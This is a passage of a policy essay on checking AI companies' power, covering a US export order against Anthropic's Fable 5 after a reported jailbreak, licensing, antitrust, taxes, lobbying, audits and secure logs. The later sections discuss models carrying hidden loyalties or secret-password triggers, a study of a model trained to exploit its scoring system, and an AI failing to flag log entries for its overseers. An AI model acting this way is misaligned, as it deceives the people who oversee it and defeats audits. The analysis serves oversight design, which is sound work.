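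If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers only of abilities they could get elsewhere. But the results cover only one jailbreak. Anthropic itself expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and it says the underlying model is better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. The government therefore had good reason to worry about the safeguards, but the known evidence for an emergency was thin. The government published none, and Anthropic had a financial stake in its own evidence because it was losing sales.

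The order came while Anthropic was fighting in court the Defense Department's February decision to designate it a "supply chain risk." Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. These facts are consistent with retaliation but do not prove it. The government restricted an OpenAI model two weeks after the order, which counts against the idea that it was interested only in Anthropic.

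### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, fix them and cooperate with the government, according to a Reuters report carried by DW. Reuters had seen the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often.

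Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and assign engineers to help test them. It will also provide computing power for government research and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened without the order.

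Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Export officials normally approve transactions rather than products. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers could not have learned from the announcement what their own models would need for approval.

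### From one letter to a licensing system

Ten days before the order, President Trump had taken the opposite approach in Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the text expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the president could not have created a licensing requirement without authority from Congress, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

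After the action against Anthropic, the government obtained limits on the next major release without an export-control letter. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed voluntarily. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

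OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release, which the administration approved on 8 July.

Several critics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system for AI models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day of OpenAI's launch. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's August paper for Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that although no single step created a licence requirement, officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public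 can have it. Developers that consider refusing also know what happened to Anthropic.

The argument is persuasive about the effect on developers, although two cases are a small sample and approval for GPT-5.6 took only 12 days. A developer could still refuse and challenge any order in court, but that would be a large risk for a company that needs the government's goodwill, and a customer, not Anthropic, brought the suit over the June order. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects that developers will have to ask permission before releasing a model and that officials will often refuse. Officials could also delay a release by taking longer over their tests.

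An ordinary licensing system would publish its criteria. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and then declined to release it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process led by an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency, in which classified benchmarks determine which models are covered. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

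Some of this can legitimately be kept secret, because a detailed test for hacking ability or a list of the weaknesses it had found could help attackers. But that does not justify keeping the deadlines, the right of appeal or the name of the official who decides secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the present rules outsiders might not find out.

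### How well the order would restrain a powerful company

The June order worked faster than almost any other legal tool could. If a company were about to release a model that could manipulate voters or act on a secret loyalty when used in government offices, a letter could stop the release the same evening. This works only while the company runs the model on its own servers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them.

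The order would do much less to restrain a company that used its model only internally. Anthropic's American employees could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence while customers had no access. The letter also named only those two models. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls, so even foreign employees could have used a stronger model than the restricted ones.

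A ban on foreign nationals locks fewer engineers at American laboratories out of their own models than Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) claim in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They argue that it excludes most engineers, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff were born abroad. But many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. The ban could still have slowed Anthropic's work, perhaps including work on the safeguards, until the second letter exempted its staff.

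Blocking a release can increase a company's private advantage. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. If a government review delayed each release by 30 days, that lead would grow to about three months. The developer would lose sales during the delay, but its staff could keep using the model for research while rivals could not study or distil it. Forethought's study identifies such exclusive access as one of the main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup. Developers could avoid some of the delay by having the government test a model while they prepared it for sale.

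The institute proposes requiring developers to disclose their internal models. The strongest version would require a company to give agencies access to a model as soon as it surpassed the company's previous best. A weaker version would require regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what internal models can do and how much computing power they use. The institute wants these rules mainly to protect secrets from China, but the reports would also help officials notice a company building a dangerous private lead.

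Export law also does not regulate a company's ownership, wealth or lobbying. Anthropic did lose sales and some foreign customers' trust because of the June order. The Chinese developer Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised that customers could use it across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a response to the order. A company cannot train a frontier model overnight, so the order could have influenced only the release's timing and marketing. Such lost sales weaken the company that the government happens to target and may help its American competitors.

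### The blocking power that Anthropic proposed

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic repeated the call on 12 June while objecting to the order, and asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That process would differ from the order mainly in how the government reaches its decision.

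| | The June 2026 order | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law | A new statute on AI models |
| Models covered | Two models from one company | All models above a compute threshold |
| Reason for blocking | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | Unacceptable risk of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up the other three |
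| Evidence | A report that the government did not publish | Tests by outside experts |
| Protection against abuse | A lawsuit after the order takes effect | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

Under Amodei's system, Fable 5 might have stayed on sale. Anthropic reports that government, British and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Keeping the model on sale would have suited Anthropic, which is a reason to scrutinize its preference for a slower process. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, waiting for a full outside assessment could have done real harm.

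A statute could allow for emergencies without leaving everything to officials. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use and that Congress write them into law. Legislators would also have to decide whether "deployment" includes a company's internal use. If it does not, the statute would have the same gap as the June order.

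Leicht thinks outside evaluators would make officials less dependent on the intelligence agencies for technical advice. He wants Congress to pass a law soon, even a modest one, because laws written in a crisis have often given the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

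## Competition law and taxes as limits on corporate power

Unlike an order that blocks a model's release, competition law, taxes and rules on political spending can change a company's market share, its owners' fortunes and its lobbying budget. The United States passed its first national competition statute, the Sherman Act, in 1890 to deal with trusts in industries such as oil and sugar. The law fits AI companies less well, because part of their power may come from models they use themselves and do not sell.

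### What competition law can do

Merger review can stop companies from buying their rivals. In the United States, companies must notify the government before completing a large deal. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can then ask a court to block the deal if it may substantially lessen competition.

Monopoly cases deal with companies that are already dominant. American law allows a company to have a monopoly, but forbids it to win or keep one by shutting out rivals, for example through exclusive contracts. A developer whose AI did better research could therefore pull any distance ahead of its rivals without breaking competition law.

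A stronger measure is to separate lines of business. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that governments could keep model developers out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Google designs chips, rents them out through its cloud, trains models and sells applications, so a broad rule would break it into several companies. Those companies would lose any advantage Google gets from designing its chips and models together.

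Access and interoperability duties require a company to deal with its rivals without breaking it up. A cloud company might have to rent chips to outside developers on the terms it gives its own researchers, or a phone maker might have to let competing assistants use the features its own assistant uses. These duties need constant supervision because a company that must serve its rivals has a strong incentive to serve them slowly or at a high price.

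### How concentrated the AI industry is

In a 2026 policy brief on competition in AI, the OECD found heavy concentration in chips and cloud computing but a changeable market for models.

| Layer | Evidence | Main risk to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | Developers depend on very few suppliers, which can favour large or affiliated buyers |
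| Cloud | The three largest companies had 74 per cent of the market in 2023 | Cloud companies can bundle AI with their other services |
| Models | The number of language-model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026 | A leader's advantages in data and self-improving AI can accumulate |
| Applications | No comparable market shares | Default settings and bundling can lock users in |

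The OECD measures competition between models by plotting each model's price against its quality and finding the best quality available at each price. Eight developers now have a model on this "economic frontier", up from two about three years ago, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

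The Trump administration and some legal scholars take this turnover as a reason to leave the industry alone. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now" because at least five developers keep overtaking one another. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of intervention, likewise sees entry and rivalry in a market that others say the largest technology companies have captured.

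Other scholars warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive, but using it to answer a question is cheap. More users also bring more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*.

The comparison with railways has a weakness, because a track lasts for decades while a model loses its lead within months. The leader has to keep paying to train new models, and each generation gives rivals another chance. That would change if the leader's AI made its next model much cheaper or better than anything a rival could build. The OECD's measure would be slow to detect this because it covers only models on sale. It also counts a cheap, mediocre model as on the frontier if nothing better is available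 at that price, so the eight developers on the frontier may not all be close to the best model.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with a single company scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with many tiny companies scores close to zero.

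Suppose five developers have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the market for AI models. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest merge, their combined share of 25 per cent contributes 625 instead of 225 + 100, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* always raises the index by 2*ab*, here 2 × 15 × 10.

Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, which the Trump administration kept when it took office, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100. This merger far exceeds both thresholds. It would also have narrowly exceeded the previous guidelines' thresholds of 2,500 and 200.

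The companies could still try to rebut the presumption by arguing that neither can afford to train frontier models alone, and that together they would compete more strongly with the market leader. A court might find that persuasive because compute is so expensive.

The same arithmetic shows how concentrated the supply of chips and cloud computing is. Nvidia's 90 per cent share gave the chip market an index of at least 8,100. The three companies with 74 per cent of the cloud market contribute at least about 1,825 to that market's index, the figure if they are equal in size.

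### What market shares leave out

A large company can gain influence over a smaller one without a merger. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, FTC staff found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had received various combinations of revenue shares, consultation rights and exclusivity in return for their investments. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* interprets that report as an early indication of the current FTC's approach. If the largest developer in the example above bought a stake in the smallest and became its only supplier of computing power, the index would stay at 2,250, whereas a full merger would raise it by 600.

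*Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* describes a class action, filed in October 2025, in which private plaintiffs challenged a deal that made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing provider.

A company can also hire a rival's staff and license its technology, leaving an empty company behind. Microsoft did this with the start-up Inflection in 2024. British authorities treated the arrangement as a merger but cleared it. Skrmetti, who is Tennessee's attorney general, and Frazier warn that American regulators are being as passive about AI acquisitions as they were when the large social media companies bought young competitors.

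Overly strict merger control could also hurt start-ups, because investors fund small companies partly on the chance that a large one will buy them. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* argues that deterring mergers less would give AI start-ups a better chance. This argument is plausible for a company that makes a narrow product, but weaker for the sale of one of the few companies able to train frontier models.

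Market shares also don't show whether competitors depend on the same suppliers. A market split equally among five developers looks competitive even if all five run on Nvidia chips and rent computing capacity from the same three cloud companies. A supplier that gave one of them earlier or cheaper access could decide which developer led the next generation of models.

The largest omission is internal deployment, because market shares measure only sales. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would lose customers and market share even as its technical lead grew. If the 10 per cent developer in the example had an unreleased model a year ahead of everyone else's, the index would not reflect it. To detect such a lead, competition authorities would need information about what companies run internally, which safety regulators are more likely to collect.

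### How long the cases take

The main American cases against technology companies began before ChatGPT existed and ended after AI had changed the markets in question.

| Case | Began | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government against Google, over internet search | October 2020 | September 2025: limits on contracts and some data sharing, but no break-up | Almost 5 years |
| FTC against Meta, over buying Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | November 2025: Meta won | Almost 5 years |
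| British review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | December 2023 | March 2025: not a merger the authority could review | 15 months |
| Italian case against Meta, over AI on WhatsApp | July 2025 | December 2025: temporary order to stop excluding rival chatbots | 5 months |

In the Google case, the judge barred exclusive contracts for the Gemini assistant, a product that did not exist when the government sued. He refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google to answer people's questions. In the Meta case, the FTC failed to prove that the company still had a monopoly, because users had meanwhile moved to services such as TikTok. Markets sometimes correct themselves faster than courts do, but by the end of a five-year case against an AI developer, the models it had at the start would be many generations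 old.

The Italian authority acted quickly because its order was temporary, so it did not have to prove the whole case before stopping conduct that could do lasting damage. The European Commission opened its own case on the same WhatsApp policy in December 2025, and two months later told Meta it intended to impose temporary measures too.

The FTC has also begun to investigate frontier developers directly. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the agency had opened an investigation earlier in the year and would soon demand information. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) says the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, so it may not address market power.

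### Europe's rules set in advance

The European Union wrote the Digital Markets Act because competition cases were taking too long. The act, whose duties took effect in March 2024, lists what the largest platforms must and must not do, and the Commission can enforce these rules without first proving harm to competition.

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers". The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of €75 billion. The company must also provide a service on the act's list, which includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above others in search results or combine people's data across its services without their consent.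 It must also let competitors connect to certain features of its systems. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated violations. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, far below those limits.

The act has no separate category for AI models, but it covers AI built into a listed service. In January 2026 the Commission therefore began to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants. The Commission gave itself six months, about a tenth of the time the American search case took. A chatbot sold on its own is harder to classify, because it is partly a search engine and partly an assistant.

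These rules could stop a phone or search company from using its position to push its own AI on people, which would keep rival assistants available. They would do little about a developer with a runaway lead in research, because the act opens up services that outsiders already use and doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model.

### Why developers want an exemption

Competition law also forbids agreements between rivals, including some that might make AI safer. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does worse because neither can rely on the other. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He acknowledged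 that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement between labs to stop developing or releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output, which courts treat as illegal whatever the justification. Courts judge most agreements between competitors more flexibly, by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

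Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. A court might be more receptive to a safety defence involving AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not customers. A company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

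Felstead applies this to a scheme in which outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme carries little legal risk but also has little effect. A formal agreement with checks and penalties would work better, but it would be much easier to attack in court because the checks and penalties would be evidence that an agreement exists.

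Joint work against distillation raises a similar difficulty. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Each company sees only part of a campaign, so shared lists of suspicious accounts could help them all.

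The government added to the uncertainty in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to remove this obstacle. The House version has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year.

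The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and help one another with specified AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, use or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. The risks include theft or distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI self-improvement that makes the other risks more likely.

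A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such a risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows an insubstantial part of the conduct to serve other aims. Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The attorney general could still seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the cooperation was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

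Just Security's article is the fullest defence of the bill, and its writers helped to develop the proposal. They argue that agency guidance would not be enough because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the agencies announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about attacks, but companies were still unsure, so Congress passed an exemption the following year. However, that exemption covers only information and assistance, and an agreement to delay a product goes much further.

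### Objections to the exemption

Hanley and Rao, who in October 2026 called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, want to structure safety talks differently until Washington provides leadership. Some in the Trump administration share their suspicion. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Ferguson thinks the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. The administration has since criticised the request as an attempt to build defences against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

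Law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding. She worries more about liability. Investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous lawsuits, and competition gives each company a reason to avoid causing harm that would get it sued. A cartel could escape those pressures and use its size to gain political influence.

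The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can withdraw it when the technology changes, while a statute may stay in force long after it has stopped making sense.

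The information-sharing part of the bill answers most of these objections. It addresses a real problem and does not permit companies to fix prices, divide markets or exchange information about costs. The part on delays is riskier. The bill's list of practices that remain illegal refers only to information sharing. Companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay but need not wait for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last. The department must keep the notices confidential. If the companies proved a genuine safety purpose, harm to competition would not be enough to stop them.

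Those terms could add to the power of the companies involved. Two leading developers could agree to postpone the public release of their models while both kept using them internally. Just Security defends a version of this, in which companies would first release new models only to trusted partners so that Chinese developers could not distil them. The delay may serve a good purpose, but it would also lengthen the companies' private lead. A government review before release can have the same effect.

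Congress could reduce this danger by limiting how long each agreement lasts, publishing a summary of each notice and requiring any delay to also cover internal use. Felstead prefers a statute that makes every developer stop at a specified level of danger, though he thinks one is unlikely soon. Companies that obeyed such a statute would not be conspiring. OpenAI similarly argued in June 2026 that governments should make the rules and that companies should not do so alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

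### Taxes on AI companies and their owners

Taxes act directly on the fortunes of AI companies' owners, who can remain very rich even when competition lowers prices. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He does not give a rate there, but in May 2025 he floated a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model.

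Whether a tax is levied on revenue or profit affects who bears it. The American company in the earlier example supplies an AI service at a cost of 20 per unit and charges 50, because a rival could supply it at 50. It sells 50 units and makes a profit of 1,500. A 3 per cent tax on every seller's revenue would raise the price the rival needs to about 51.50, and the leader could raise its own price to match. The government would collect about 75. The leader's profit would fall by about 46, and its customers would be worse off by about 76. A 5 per cent tax on the leader's profit would also raise 75, but the price would stay at 50 and the whole tax would fall on the company.

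Taxes on profits may miss much of the wealth that AI companies create, because companies that spend heavily on chips and research may report little taxable profit while their value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars. Their owners pay capital gains tax only when they sell shares, and American law lets their heirs avoid tax on gains made before the owner's death. A wealth tax would reach these gains earlier, but it would require valuing companies whose shares are not publicly traded. That is becoming easier for frontier developers. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market in September. A listing would give the company a daily market price.

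Governments could also stop giving AI companies tax breaks. Teachout includes state tax exemptions among the special treatment the industry has already won. Ending them would raise less than a tax on large fortunes, but governments would not need a new way to measure wealth.

### Public ownership and promised windfalls

A government can share in AI profits by owning part of the companies that earn them. This idea no longer has support only on the left: in August 2025 the United States took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a broader version in 2021. Each year, large companies would pay a tax worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, in the form of shares, and a national fund would distribute shares and cash to every adult citizen. If the fund kept all the shares instead of distributing them, it would own about 22 per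 cent of each company after ten years.

Amodei's universal capital accounts would have a similar aim. Each person would hold investments in an account, so they would gain as the economy grew even if wages did not. The United States has already created small accounts of this kind, with a government deposit of $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028.

Small investment accounts would give people a stake in AI's success, but making up for widespread job losses would take much larger sums. Amodei has imagined AI and related companies worth $30 trillion. If the American public owned 5 per cent of them, each of about 340 million people would have roughly $4,400, which would pay about $130 a year at a 3 per cent return. Paying everyone $10,000 a year at the same return would require investments of about $113 trillion, almost four times the companies' combined value.

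Ownership affects power as well as income, because shares usually carry votes. If millions of people held the shares and voted them, a founder would have to answer to more people. If the government voted them all, officials would gain control over the companies, and the government might be slow to break up a monopoly that earned it billions. Nonvoting shares would avoid government control but leave the founder's power unchanged.

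Under a windfall commitment, a company promises part of any extraordinary profits before it knows whether it will earn them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a "windfall clause" in 2020. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a company promises 1 per cent of its yearly profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20 per cent of anything above that. It would owe nothing on a profit of $50 billion, and $209 billion, or about a tenth, on a profit of $2 trillion. The promise costs little today because profits on that scale are unlikely, which should make it easier to obtain now than later.

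OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can fail. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to its non-profit parent. It removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent. A promise that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to abandon. The larger problem is that a company can owe nothing by reinvesting everything it earns, as a company trying to outgrow the rest of the economy would do.

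### Whether the money would move abroad

The usual objection to taxing AI companies is that they and their owners would leave. Profits move more easily than people or factories, because a company can assign its software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. A frontier developer's most valuable assets, its model weights and ideas, are easy to assign this way.

Moving the whole business is harder. The OECD finds that developers in the United States or China build the overwhelming majority of leading models, so an American developer would have few places to go with comparable investors, staff and computing power. A company also cannot move a data centre once it is built, although it can build the next one elsewhere. American citizens owe American tax wherever they live, and wealthy ones who renounce their citizenship may owe tax on unrealised gains.

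Governments can also tax sales where the customers are. A company that moved its headquarters would still owe the tax unless it stopped selling in that market. This would help countries that have no frontier developers. The OECD expects these countries to capture only a small share of the profits from developing AI. Their taxes could provoke retaliation from the United States, as some European taxes on digital services already have.

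A common minimum tax rate would give companies less reason to move. Well over a hundred countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinational companies. In January 2026 they exempted groups with American parent companies from its main provisions, because the United States has its own minimum taxes. The exemption covers nearly all the leading Western AI companies. The country that hosts the developers could therefore tax AI profits heavily, but the agreement will not require it to.

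### Lobbying and campaign money

Taxes on wealth would have to be extremely high to limit political spending. In federally required reports, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, has backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, which is less than 0.02 per cent of Musk's fortune. A tax that took half of such a fortune would still leave its owner able to pay that amount many times over.

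Political donations from the AI industry support more than one side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Competition between donors makes it less likely that one company will get everything it wants, but it does not help people whose interests differ from those of every AI company, such as workers whose jobs the companies plan to automate.

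A limit on this spending would need a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment, because the Court decided in 2010 that companies may spend as much as they like on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Existing law bars federal contractors from giving to candidates or political groups in federal elections, and many AI companies have government contracts. But the ban does not stop their executives and investors from giving their own money, and much of the spending comes from them.

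Disclosure is easier to strengthen. Lobbying reports cover contacts with federal officials but leave out most advertising, grants to research groups and lobbying in state capitals. Some political groups do not have to name their donors. The OECD identifies weak transparency and lobbying as ways dominant companies can bend regulation in their favour. Congress could require AI companies to report all their political spending in one place, including money that passes through trade associations. It could also lengthen the ban on former officials lobbying their old colleagues. Matching small donations with public money would help candidates who refuse support from the industry, without limiting anyone else's spending.

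## Rules on how AI companies build, use and govern their models

Competition law and taxes change whom a company competes with and how much money its owners keep, but managers still decide which models to train, who may use them and what to tell the public. Rules on a company's internal conduct address those decisions, and can apply to models the company has never sold.

Most safety rules deal with accidents and misuse by outsiders, and assume that the company's leaders want to prevent both. A filter that blocks questions about nerve gas works against customers, but a chief executive can order staff to run a copy of the model without it. A rule meant to stop a leader has to work even when that leader wants it to fail. In practice, someone the leader cannot dismiss must hold some of the information or have the power to refuse.

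Forethought illustrates the problem with a fictional company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would harm productivity, so the system obeys any legal instruction. A leader could later tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. A rule about accidents or hackers would not cover this, because the system would be working as designed and the instruction would come from inside the company.

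Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while trying to seize power. It still expects safeguards to help, because no leader can remove government oversight on their own and some people would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

### Disclosure and outside audits

A company that has to disclose its capabilities and how it uses its models internally will find it harder to build a long lead in secret. Forethought wants developers to report what their models can do, which rules they train the models to follow and how they use their compute. A large secret project would show up in the compute figures as usage that known products and experiments don't account for.

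Reports on internal models can come too late. The America First Policy Institute estimated that internal models run about two months ahead of public ones. If so, a company that reported every three months might describe a model that customers already had. Companies also write these reports themselves and are usually allowed to withhold trade secrets. Even METR could not publish most of its strongest evidence about Anthropic.

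An outside audit checks the company's account and is the main defence against secret loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it, and to confirm that the company runs the same version they tested.

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much auditors' access to a model matters. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not. The model was not a sophisticated deceiver, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors full access than for expecting them to catch a model that carefully hides its aims.

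Questions alone are a poor test of whether a model has a hidden loyalty. Suppose the loyalty shows in one conversation in a million. An auditor who runs 100,000 random conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000), and would need about 3 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance. If the loyalty responds only to a long secret password, random testing will practically never find it.

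Auditors also need independence from the executives they are checking. Accounting law offers a model. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies to have independent directors, rather than managers, hire and pay the financial auditor, and it created a public board to inspect auditing firms. No such board exists yet for AI auditing, and far fewer people have the skills to audit AI than to audit accounts.

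### Whistleblowers, security and logs

Executives who want to misuse a model have so far needed employees' help, and any of those employees could disclose the misuse. Legal protection makes disclosure more likely by forbidding the company to punish them, and it can also void contracts that buy their silence. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

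This protection weakens as AI takes over the work, because fewer people have to watch over more of it. Forethought therefore wants AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. Those refusals only help if the leader cannot retrain the systems, so they also depend on security.

AI companies normally design their security to prevent theft. Forethought wants it also to stop senior executives from secretly altering a training run or obtaining a copy of a model without its safeguards. One method is to require two people from different departments to approve any change to a frontier model's weights. Another is to keep a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting or editing an entry breaks the chain. If an outside body holds copies of the log, the company cannot rebuild the chain undetected.

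Logs record what happened but do not prevent it, and somebody has to read them. A company that generates billions of log entries will use AI to search them, and a secretly loyal AI system could fail to flag the important ones. Two-person approval fails if one executive can fire both approvers.

### Limits on one person's compute and shared access to strong models

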